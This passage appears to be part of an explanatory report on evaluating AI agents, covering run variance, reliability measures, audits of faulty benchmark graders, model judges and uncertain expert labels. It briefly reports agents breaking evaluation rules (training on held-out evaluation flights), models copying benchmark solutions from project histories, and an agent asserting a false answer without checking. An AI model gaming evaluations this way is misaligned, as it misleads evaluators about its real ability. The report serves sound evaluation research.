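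The 584 runs came in three parts. The first covered six scaffolds and six open-weight models, usually with three runs per pairing. The second had 52 runs for each of the six pairings of three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash). The third had 52 runs for each of those three scaffolds with a larger model, GLM-5.3.

In the second part, the pairings' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. Runs of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, so two runs of the same pairing could easily differ by more than the highest and lowest averages did. Almost none of this variation came from the grader, because retraining and rescoring the same program changed its score by only about 0.0002.

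Small comparisons were therefore unreliable. When the researchers compared two scaffolds on the same model by the average of three runs each, the weaker scaffold came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. They estimate that telling scaffolds apart on one model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. GLM-5.3 beat GLM-5.3 Flash by an average of 0.0091 (7.1 standard errors), but Flash would still win 28% of comparisons based on one run of each. The gain from Flash to GLM-5.3 was more than twice as large in the pi scaffold as in either of the other two.

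Running an agent a few times was much more useful for getting a good program than for ranking agents. Keeping the best of three attempts that followed the rules raised the median score by 0.0081, nearly as much as using the larger model did. The larger model cost about fifteen times as much per run at list prices.

Running the agents many times also helped reveal rare rule violations. The rules barred agents from training on a labelled set of flights meant only for evaluation, and from calculating features from the batch of flights the program was predicting. Ten of the 312 runs in the second part broke one of these rules. At that rate, an evaluator who made only three runs would see no violation about 91% of the time. The ten runs included the seven highest scores, and excluding them lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. Repetition alone would not have been enough to detect the violations,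 because these runs looked like the agents' greatest successes until the researchers read the code.

### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared models released over about two years. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the first version covered 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs, each a pass through a whole set of tasks. The final version covers 15 models, up to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted each of 165 GAIA questions and 26 τ-bench airline tasks five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it.

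The study's twelve measures fall under four headings.

| Heading | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, and resources used |
| Robustness | Accuracy under tool failures, changed data formats, and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Three measures of how well stated confidence matches success |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks constraints, and how much harm results |

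Outcome consistency is the measure closest to the run variance. Each task scores (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is its observed pass rate, and the scores are averaged over tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the outcomes agree, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The first version of the study mistakenly gave every split result a score of zero. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains the correction and gives the new scores, which range from 0.55 to 0.87. The four most accurate agents, which succeeded on about 75% to 80% of tasks, scored between 0.81 and 0.87. The formula implies that each of them had mixed outcomes on between 14% and 30% of tasks.

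The measure has two weaknesses as a guide to long-run behavior. First, it makes an agent look more consistent than it is, because the pass rate is estimated from only five runs. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0 but would average 0.2. Rabanser and colleagues chose the formula to describe the runs they observed, not to estimate what would happen over many more. Second, the measure counts consistent failure as consistency. The least accurate agent on the tracker, with 16.7% accuracy, scored 0.80, while one with 50.3% accuracy scored 0.55.

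The study's main finding is that overall reliability, which combines consistency, predictability and robustness, rose much less than accuracy over the two years. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' runs differ more because these models have more ways to approach a task. Part of the smaller models' consistency may also come from failing the same tasks every time.

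### Results from stronger agents

Bjarnason and colleagues' best configuration solved 63.8% of its problems, and newer models have also overtaken GPT-5 and most of the models in the Princeton study. Experiments from the second half of 2026 include stronger agents, though usually with only two to five repeats.

A convenient way to compare these experiments is by how often two runs on the same task end differently. For a task with success probability ρ, the chance of this is 2ρ(1−ρ), so the average over tasks is twice the run variance. *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate parts of user interfaces, shows why this rate is worth reporting beside the score. GPT-5 mini, working from images of the screen, scored 52.5% on 278 tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different outcome in the second run, with equal numbers changing from pass to fail and from fail to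 pass. *WatchPoint* (2026) found similar changes at temperature 0 on web-development tasks, with the models M2.7 and GLM-5.

*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave models samples of simulated data, some with a weak pattern and some with none, and recorded whether they concluded that returns were predictable. It made three runs on each sample with Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's Sol and Terra. It also tested Qwen3-32B, one of the models in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment.

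The table lists these results with the earlier ones for GAIA and for GPT-6 Astra, whose results varied on only two of 50 tasks in *cua-speedrun*.

| Model | Tasks | Chance that two runs end differently |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (low reasoning effort) | Desktop tasks | About 2% |
| GPT-4o | Hardest GAIA questions | 9% |
| M2.7 | Web development | 12% |
| Opus | Simulated returns | 12% |
| GLM-5 | Web development | 13% |
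| Sol | Simulated returns | 15% |
| GPT-5 mini | Interface components | 17% |
| GPT-5 | Hardest GAIA questions | 19% |
| Terra | Simulated returns | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | Simulated returns | 47% |

On the simulated returns, two runs of Qwen3-32B disagreed almost as often as two coin tosses would, and far more often than two runs of the stronger models did on the same kind of data. Evaluators should therefore be wary of applying variances measured on Qwen3-32B to a frontier agent. Low disagreement is not always a good sign, since GPT-4o's runs agreed because they nearly always failed, while GPT-6 Astra's agreed because they mostly succeeded. Astra's 2% may not hold on harder tasks. At higher effort settings it scores only 75% to 77% on OSWorld 2.0, a harder set of computer tasks, which leaves more room for outcomes to vary.

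Stronger agents sometimes vary less between runs, but not always. In *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests coding agents on web applications that change over time, Claude Fable 5's overall grade had a standard deviation of 0.004 over three repeats, compared with about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Among OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the most capable (Sol) also varied least. But in *Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents make programs run faster, the highest-ranked agent, Hy4-Preview, had the largest standard deviation across three rounds (3.9 points), and the lowest-ranked, Hy3, had the smallest (0.6). Both results are tentative because three repeats give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

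A few repeats can still be enough to rank agents when they are far apart. On *Accelerate Bench*, an agent's reward on a single task varied by 7 to 13 points on average, but most of this variation cancelled out over the whole benchmark. The top two agents and the last one kept their places in every round. In *GPUPhysBench* (2026), agents write fast physics simulations. Over three runs, Anthropic's Opus met one of the benchmark's standards for speed and correctness on 64% to 66% of tasks, and OpenAI's GPT met it on 38% to 42%. A single run of each would have ranked the two correctly, which was not true of many comparisons in the flight-delay study.

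How much the runs differ also depends on the kind of work. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 four times on each of six research problems. Engineering improvements, such as using a stronger base model, appeared in every run, while improvements that depended on an insight varied more. The paper therefore looks for the best idea from any run and does not use the scores to rank agents.

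### What repeating a fixed test cannot reveal

All these experiments measure chance within a particular setup, and a model can score far below its ability in a given setup. Devstral-2 averaged 34.9% over ten repeats in R2E-Gym, with a standard error of about half a point, but scored 63.5% in nano-agent. An evaluator who had tried only R2E-Gym would have known that agent's success rate precisely and badly underestimated what the model could do. Retries gave a hint of the missing ability, since Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature 0 solved about 60% of the problems at least once in five attempts.

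Time limits can have a similar effect. Mustahsan and colleagues stopped any query that ran longer than 120 seconds and counted it as wrong. This limit may have caused some of the failures on the hardest GAIA questions. Because it applied to all 64 runs, repeating the runs would not distinguish a slow agent from an incapable one.

Repeated runs can't check the grader either. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Leaving out the faulty tasks raised accuracy considerably, but it did not reliably improve consistency. As with the single stored flight, an agent can do such a task correctly and still fail every time. (SWE-Bench-Verified has faulty tests of its own.)

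Repeated runs can also make an invalid score look more trustworthy. While preparing the final version, the Princeton researchers found that their scaffold gave agents access to GAIA's correct answers, both in a file stored beside each task and on public websites. An agent that copies the answer passes every run without solving the task. The researchers removed the answers from the file and blocked the common websites that host them.

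Repeating one test also doesn't show how well the results carry over to other conditions. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rescored their agents' programs on a million flights from 2007. On average, the programs that followed the rules improved on the starting program by only a third as much as they had on the 2006 flights. Of these 446 programs, 33 did worse than the starting program, though none had on the 2006 flights. Within a pairing, the rank correlation between programs' 2006 and 2007 scores was only 0.38.

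Rewording a task can also change an agent's accuracy. When Rabanser and colleagues tried five paraphrases of each task, the agents on the tracker kept between 76% and 96% of their original accuracy. Repeating a task with identical wording does not capture this variation.

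## Audits of benchmarks that accept only one solution

Repeated runs can't reveal a faulty grader, so someone has to compare the task, the tests and the work they rejected. In 2026, OpenAI did this for two widely used coding benchmarks and then recommended neither. Audits of desktop tasks and physics questions found similar faults. Most of the faulty graders rejected valid work, but some accepted work that was incomplete or wrong.

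### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the set of 500 software problems on which Bjarnason and colleagues made their 60,000 runs. Each problem comes from the history of an open-source Python project. The agent gets a report of a bug or a missing feature and the code from before the developers dealt with it, but not the tests that will grade its solution. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The others check that the rest of the program still works.

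The tests act as a single reference because developers usually write them to check their own fix, not every fix that might work. OpenAI knew of this weakness when it created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 from the larger SWE-bench. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed fair.

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

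| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require a particular detail of the reference solution | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Wide tests, which check for functions the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

The audit therefore found faults in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly applies the 59.4% to the whole benchmark. The engineers did not review the other 362 tasks. Some of these may also be faulty, but probably a much smaller share, since a task whose test rejects valid solutions is usually one that the model often fails.

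Choosing tasks this way also limited the kinds of fault the audit could find. Agents tend to pass tests that accept bad solutions, so most such tests would belong to the 362 tasks the engineers did not review.

One of the narrow tests comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user had asked for its diagrams to show the types that programmers declare for their variables. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name, but the name doesn't appear in the task description. An agent that produces correct diagrams using a differently named function fails with an import error before the tests check any diagrams.

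An example of wide tests comes from sympy, a program for symbolic mathematics. One of its functions looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a given number leave the same remainder when divided by p. In the task description, models are told only that the function misses the solution x = 0. The developers fixed this fault and two others together, and the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the reported fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

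### Why more runs do not help

Suppose that an agent's work is valid in 80% of runs. The grader rejects 20% of valid work and accepts 5% of invalid work. The expected score is

0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65

More runs bring the measured score closer to 65%, not 80%. The table shows a typical 95% interval for an evaluator who trusts the grader.

| Runs | Standard error | Typical 95% interval | Includes the true 80%? |
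|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.151 | 0.35 to 0.95 | Yes |
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.56 to 0.74 | No |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.62 to 0.68 | No |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.64 to 0.66 | No |

Increasing the number of runs from ten to a thousand makes the evaluator confident in a figure that is 15 points too low, whereas the uncertainty after ten runs still allowed for the true figure.

In general, let v be the probability of valid work, r the share of valid work that the grader rejects, and a the share of invalid work that it accepts. The score converges on v(1 − r) + (1 − v)a. An evaluator who knows r and a can recover the true rate:

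v = (score − a) / (1 − r − a)

In the example, this gives 0.60/0.75 = 0.80. But the evaluator can't work out r or a from the pass rate and has to estimate them by checking results by hand. Suppose the evaluator knows that a is 5%, examines 100 valid results and finds that the grader rejected 20. The estimate of r then has a standard error of 4 points, so r could reasonably be anywhere from 12% to 28%. Even with unlimited runs, v could still be between 0.72 and 0.90, and the evaluator would have to check more results by hand to narrow that range.

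Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. If the grader rejected 10% of valid work and accepted 40% of invalid work, the same agent would score 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80. This would match the agent's true success rate, but one in ten passes would be for invalid work.

Grading errors are rarely spread evenly across tasks. The pylint tests reject nearly every valid solution, while the tests for another task may reject none. An average rejection rate of 20% could mean that one task in five is almost impossible to pass. In Milletarì and Kundu's formula, these errors would count as a difference between tasks. Adding more tasks from the same source would not help, because the new tasks would have the same kinds of fault.

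### How exposure to reference solutions raises scores

An agent may pass a narrow test because it learned the required detail in training. The projects behind SWE-bench Verified and their developers' fixes are public. OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included statements that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1 or 4.2 and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

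To look for memorised solutions more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the reference fix and could vary its questions over up to 15 turns. One judge model rated how much task-specific detail each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer itself. Each of the three models tested could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini produced the developers' change and its exact line numbers when given a task's identifier.

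These results show that the models had seen some of the solutions, but not how much this raised their scores. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, but GPT-5.2 may have passed some of them by guessing a natural name, or the reviewers may have been wrong to think them almost impossible.

Exposure matters most when evaluators compare agents. A grader that errs at the same rates with every agent shrinks the gaps between their scores but leaves their order unchanged. Exposure can change the order because it affects how often the grader rejects an agent's valid work. Suppose a second agent does valid work in 75% of runs but has seen many of the developers' fixes and uses the names the tests require. If the grader rejects 5% of this agent's valid work and accepts 5% of its invalid work, the agent scores 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.725, which is higher than the better agent's 0.65.

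*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) measured the effect of hidden names on SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of larger coding tasks. Of its 98 graded milestones, 25 had a test that depended on a name or file path that the description didn't state and the agent could not infer. Across 35 published runs, sections of code with such a dependency failed 80.6% of the time, compared with 48.4% for similar sections without one. The affected sections might have been harder in other ways, but when Ding withheld one hidden name from the reference solution, the tests failed to compile in 126 of 128 cases.

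The affected tests favoured agents that reproduced the original names, so a reversal like the one in the example is possible. It did not happen in this benchmark, where removing those tests left the overall ranking much the same. Ding also found that the problem depends on how designers build a benchmark. In four other benchmarks, it affected a third or more of the tasks whose descriptions were release notes or model-written summaries, but almost none of the tasks that designers had screened or written to match their tests.

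### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had introduced this benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro*, with 1,865 longer problems from 41 projects. They stated that people had verified every task and that each came with enough context to be solvable. In the next eight months, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

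OpenAI then audited the public tasks and reported the results in July. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews of the flagged tasks followed:

- In the agent-assisted review, AI agents inspected each project's code, ran the tests and looked at how models had failed. After several independent passes, a researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the 731.
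- In the human review, five experienced software engineers examined each task and formed a view before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. These percentages, unlike the 59.4% in the earlier audit, are shares of the whole set. But neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the count excludes any faults the filter missed.

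Many of the faults were narrow tests, which OpenAI now calls "overly strict tests", or wide tests, which it now calls "underspecified prompts". Other tasks had misleading instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the task description asked for one space but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

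The audit also found low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature and so pass incomplete work. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, or about 69. The agent-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%, or about 30. This was the biggest difference between the two reviews, and it matters because low-coverage tests raise scores, while the other faults mostly lower them.

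Models can sometimes pass broken tasks. A model that passes 80.3% of the 731 tasks fails about 144. If 200 tasks are broken, the model must have passed at least 56 of them, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses or memorised solutions may explain others. Some models also cheated. The Decoder reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding agent index in June, after finding that models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

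When DeepSWE replaced the earlier benchmark in the index, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. The change can't be attributed to copying alone, because DeepSWE has different tasks as well as different tests.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) criticises OpenAI for publishing the findings of both audits without identifying the tasks it judged faulty, so other researchers can't check its judgements or recalculate old scores with those tasks excluded. The omission is more serious because OpenAI competes on these benchmarks. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an account of what reviewers checked and removed, which unstated details the tests require, and what the designers did about leaked solutions. Ganhotra also wants developers to publish a second score for any subset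 of tasks that is cleaner than the rest.

### Desktop tasks with several routes to success

OSWorld-Verified tests agents on ordinary desktop software and checks the result of each task with a script specific to that task. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 361 of the tasks, and the scripts passed 55.9% of the runs, or about 202. They checked all the passes by hand and found no mistakes. Two annotators then reviewed the rejected runs. One judged 37 of them successful and the other 35, with 34 runs in common.

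Adding those 34 runs raises the number of successes to 236 and the score to 65.4%. The scripts therefore rejected about 14% of valid runs and accepted no invalid ones. The estimate is conservative, because the researchers kept the script's verdict whenever the annotators disagreed.

The rejected runs included these:

- A task asked for the Chrome browser's language to be changed to Korean. The agent did it with typed commands instead of through the menus.
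- A task asked the agent to find a photograph of Mount Hua and rename the file after the mountain. The agent called it "Mount Huashan.jpg". The script accepted "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg", but not that combination.
- A task asked for a new column in a table that occupied columns A and B. The agent put it in column D, and the script looked only in column C.

The column case is more debatable than the other two, because most people would expect a new column to go next to the existing ones.

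A faulty grader also distorts the evaluation of other graders. Cui and colleagues built an AI agent that verifies other agents' work by looking at screenshots, opening files and operating the software. When they took the scripts' verdicts as the truth, only 79.2% of the runs that this verifier passed counted as successes. The figure rose to 94.0% with the annotators' corrections, because many of the verifier's apparent mistakes were the scripts' mistakes.

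### Physics questions with wrong or incomplete answer keys

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited professors and graduate researchers to check questions from six physics benchmarks, where each question should have one right answer. For four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions on which the graders had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. There were 250 such questions.

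| Cause of the rejection | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference answer | 143 | 57% |
| Correct answer that the grader failed to recognise | 95 | 38% |
| Real error by the model | 12 | 5% |

The benchmark or its grader was at fault on 95% of these 250 questions. An evaluator who relied on repeated runs would have taken all 250 as the clearest evidence of what the model could not do.

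In one question, the model had to find the tension in a rope tied around three balls on a table, with a fourth ball resting on top of them. The reference answer was (√6/18)P, where P is the weight of a ball. The model answered P/(3√6), which is equal, but the grader compared the form of the two expressions and gave no credit. In another question, about a lattice of interacting spins, the wording allowed two conventions that gave energies differing by a factor of four.

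Correcting such faults raised the scores. On CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% after the physicists repaired 29 of the 50 questions and removed one. The rise on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, from 47.3% to 78.7%, is harder to interpret because the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. The corrected scores on this and three other benchmarks may also be somewhat too high, because the physicists reviewed only rejected answers and would have missed wrong answers that the grader accepted.

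Experts make mistakes in new questions too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. At first, GPT-6 Astra seemed to have failed several of them, but a further check with the specialists found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the specialists corrected their work, Astra's answer was right in each of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

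The benchmark's designers had asked for numerical answers to prevent disputes over equivalent expressions, but after the final runs they found two problems that did not fully specify which conventions to use. They widened the answer key to accept the conventions the tested agents had chosen. A future agent that chose a different valid convention would still lose the point.

The checking in *TheoPhysEval* began with disagreements between Astra and the specialists, so it could have missed an error that both made. An agent and a specialist are unlikely to reach the same wrong answer by chance, because the answers are long numbers, but they could both rely on the same mistaken formula. A weaker agent would have been less useful for finding errors, because its disagreements would have given the researchers less reason to suspect the answer key.

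### When a task has many checks

Many benchmarks apply several checks to each piece of work, and their designers must decide how to combine the results. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gathered 923,158 records from 30 agent benchmarks. For the three benchmarks that recorded several checks per task, it scored the same runs in different ways.

| Benchmark | Agents | Runs that pass every check | Average share of checks passed | Runs that pass at least half the checks | Rank correlation |
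|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarveyAI-Lab (legal work) | 5 | 0.2% | 29.3% | 30.3% | 0.975 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 7 | 80.0% | 89.2% | 98.5% | 1.000 |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 18 | 15.1% | 34.0% | 35.2% | 0.986 |

The last column compares how the agents rank when a run must pass every check with how they rank by average share of checks passed. On the legal tasks, the score was almost zero under the first rule and about 30% under the second, but the agents stayed in nearly the same order. The benchmarks had few agents in common, and Krsteski and colleagues caution that the correlations describe only these runs. The choice of rule might not have changed which agent an evaluator picked, but it would have greatly affected whether an agent seemed good enough for legal work.

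The all-or-nothing rule is also very sensitive to errors in the checks. HarveyAI-Lab has about 60 checks per task, all done by model judges. If each check independently rejected good work 1% of the time, perfect work would pass all 60 only 55% of the time. The strict rule has a purpose, since a contract with one serious mistake may be worthless. But 8.2% of the legal runs failed despite passing at least 80% of their checks, and whether those runs were useful depends on which checks they failed.

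### Judges that approve false answers

A model judge can accept valid work that a fixed test would reject, but it may also accept a false answer. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) gives an example from a simulated company, where an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to determine whether anyone had created a certain shared document involving an employee called Jamie on a particular day. The document existed, but the agent never opened it and answered that nobody had created it.

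Flynt gave two other models the question and the agent's answer to score. Kimi-K2.6 scored the answer 0.90 out of 1 and praised the agent for checking all the activity on that date. ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. *GroundEval*, which uses fixed rules to compare the answer and the agent's recorded searches with the company's data, scored it 0.

This is one worked example, so it doesn't show how often judges make such mistakes. The judges also had much less information, because Flynt gave them neither the correct answer nor the record of the agent's searches. A judge that can gather its own evidence may do far better. The verifier that Cui and colleagues built could inspect the computer directly, and it agreed with the human verdicts on 92.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs.

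Fixed rules like those in *GroundEval* still depend on someone's definition of the right answer. Another of its questions is whether Patty, who works in human resources, could have known about a design discussion between two colleagues. The stored answer is no, because Patty's role gives no access to meeting transcripts. The agent answered yes, partly because Patty had attended a meeting with both colleagues. People can know about a discussion without being able to open its transcript, but Flynt treats the agent's answer as confusing attendance with permission.

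## Studies in which experts disagree about the right answer

In most of the benchmark audits, reviewers could eventually settle which answers were right. On other tasks, qualified people still disagree after careful review, so the evaluator has no agreed answer to put in the key.

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two causes of disagreement among raters. Inherent uncertainty arises when the case contains too little information to determine one answer, as when a photograph of a mole could show either of two conditions. Annotation uncertainty comes from the raters, who may be few, inexperienced, biased or careless. More raters, better training and better labelling tools reduce only annotation uncertainty. A biopsy might settle the diagnosis, but it would add information that neither the raters nor the model had.

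Suppose 60% of dermatologists would diagnose condition A from a photograph and 40% would diagnose B. A panel of five would choose A by majority vote only 68% of the time, so almost a third of panels would put B in the answer key. A panel of 101 would choose A 98% of the time. The larger panel reliably identifies the more popular diagnosis, but about 40 of its members would still diagnose B.

### From six diagnoses to a range of scores

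Stutz and colleagues studied skin photographs covering 419 conditions. Dermatologists had given each case a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that might explain what they saw. Six of them ranked the possible conditions for one lesion as follows.

| Dermatologist | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pyogenic granuloma | Hemangioma | Melanoma |
| 2 | Angiokeratoma | Atypical mole | |
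| 3 | Hemangioma | Ordinary mole, melanoma, bruising (tied) | |
| 4 | Hemangioma, melanoma, skin tag (tied) | | |
| 5 | Melanoma | | |
| 6 | Hemangioma | Melanoma | Ordinary mole |

A hemangioma is a harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma is a dangerous cancer. Stutz and colleagues turn such lists into a range of scores for a model:

1. Give each condition one point for a first place, half a point for a second and a third of a point for a third, then divide by the total. If tied conditions each get full points, hemangioma has 30% of the total and melanoma 29%. Earlier evaluations stopped here and stored hemangioma as the correct answer.
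2. Treat these percentages as uncertain. Draw a new set of percentages at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets that add up to 100% and vary around the original ones. A reliability setting controls how much they vary, and stands for how far the evaluator trusts the raters.
3. Take the leading condition in the new set as the correct answer and score the model against it.
4. Repeat for every case, 1,000 times in all. The average is the adjusted score, and the spread shows how much the score depends on doubts about the labels.

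They applied this to two models that each named three possible conditions for the lesion. Both named hemangioma, so both would count as fully correct against the single label, but only model B named melanoma. Over the repeated draws, model B included the leading condition 99% of the time and model A only 52%. A different statistical model of how dermatologists rank conditions gave 100% and 70%. The single label therefore overstated model A's performance on this case by 48 or 30 percentage points, depending on the statistical model.

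At a medium reliability setting, at least a quarter of the cases in the whole test set had no secure leading condition. The share of cases in which a model's three guesses included the leading condition varied by up to 4 percentage points between the best and worst draws. Models usually scored higher against single labels than on the average draw, and the gap was wider at settings that placed less trust in the raters. Nobody knows the right setting, so Stutz and colleagues report results over a range of settings rather than a single corrected score.

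The four classifiers they tested are now outdated. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* describes a more recent study of 652 physicians, in which a newer model did better than less experienced clinicians but not as well as experts. The earlier study's method is still useful because evaluators can apply it to any model and to many other kinds of expert label.

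A weakness of the method is that it uses only the labels, so it can't tell an ambiguous photograph from a clear one that the raters labeled badly. Stutz and colleagues discussed some of the most uncertain cases with two other dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images and only a little to rater mistakes. The exercise was informal, but it suggests that hiring more raters would not have removed most of the disagreement in those cases.

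### When raters can mark every reasonable answer

Rating forms can also fail to record what raters think, which matters for model judges because evaluators usually validate a judge by comparing its ratings with people's. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where a rater finds more than one rating reasonable. Forced choice makes the rater pick one, while a response set lets the rater mark every rating that seems reasonable.

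Suppose people are rating whether a comment is toxic. For 20% of them, only "toxic" is reasonable, for 50% only "not toxic" is, and the other 30% find both reasonable. If a rater in the last group picks "toxic" with probability f when forced to choose, the share of all raters who pick it is

0.20 + 0.30 × f

This could be anything from 20% to 50%, although nobody's view of the comment has changed. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the general equation:

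O = F(Eθ)

Here θ lists the share of raters who would mark each response set if they were careful. The matrix E contains the probabilities of slips, such as overlooking a reasonable option. F contains the probability of choosing each option from each response set, and O lists the observed shares of forced choices. Even without slips, many values of θ can produce the same O, so an evaluator can't tell from forced choices alone what raters considered reasonable.

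This can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong judge. In the table, people who find both ratings reasonable always pick "not toxic". Judge A has the same views but picks "toxic" in those cases. Judge B never finds both ratings reasonable. The judges' percentages come from asking each one many times.

| | Only "toxic" reasonable | Only "not toxic" reasonable | Both reasonable | Pick "toxic" when forced | Include "toxic" in response set |
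|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Judge A | 20% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Judge B | 20% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

Judge B matches people perfectly on forced choices, while judge A appears to perform poorly. But a website that wants to hide any comment that at least 40% of people could reasonably call toxic should hide this one, which judge A would do and judge B would not.

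Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Standard validation with forced choices selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets, though on some tasks both methods selected the same judge. In one bad case from the paper's earlier version, a measure based on forced choices favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo for rating the fluency of summaries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent, and choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points of error.

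The human response sets in these comparisons were simulated because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues tried different assumptions about how often people who chose the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one. They took the range of assumptions from the judge models' own rates, which ran from 0.10 to 0.53 on fluency. The experiment therefore shows how much harm forced choice could do if people vary as much as models do, but it doesn't measure the harm with real raters. The models are also old, although a newer judge would cause the same problem if it chose differently from people when both ratings were acceptable.

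The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "maybe" and tell raters exactly when to use it. If that isn't possible, evaluators can collect response sets, though these take raters more effort. An evaluator who already has a large set of forced choices can collect both forced choices and response sets for a small sample and use them to estimate F. In the simulations, estimating F from a sample of 100 worked almost as well as knowing it exactly.

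### Why a good expert can score 60%

When the answer key comes from a majority vote, even a good expert will often disagree with it. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) model an expert's agreement with the key as the toss of a biased coin, where p is the probability that the expert gives the majority's answer. The expert's expected accuracy is then p, and its standard error has the same formula as that of an agent's pass rate.

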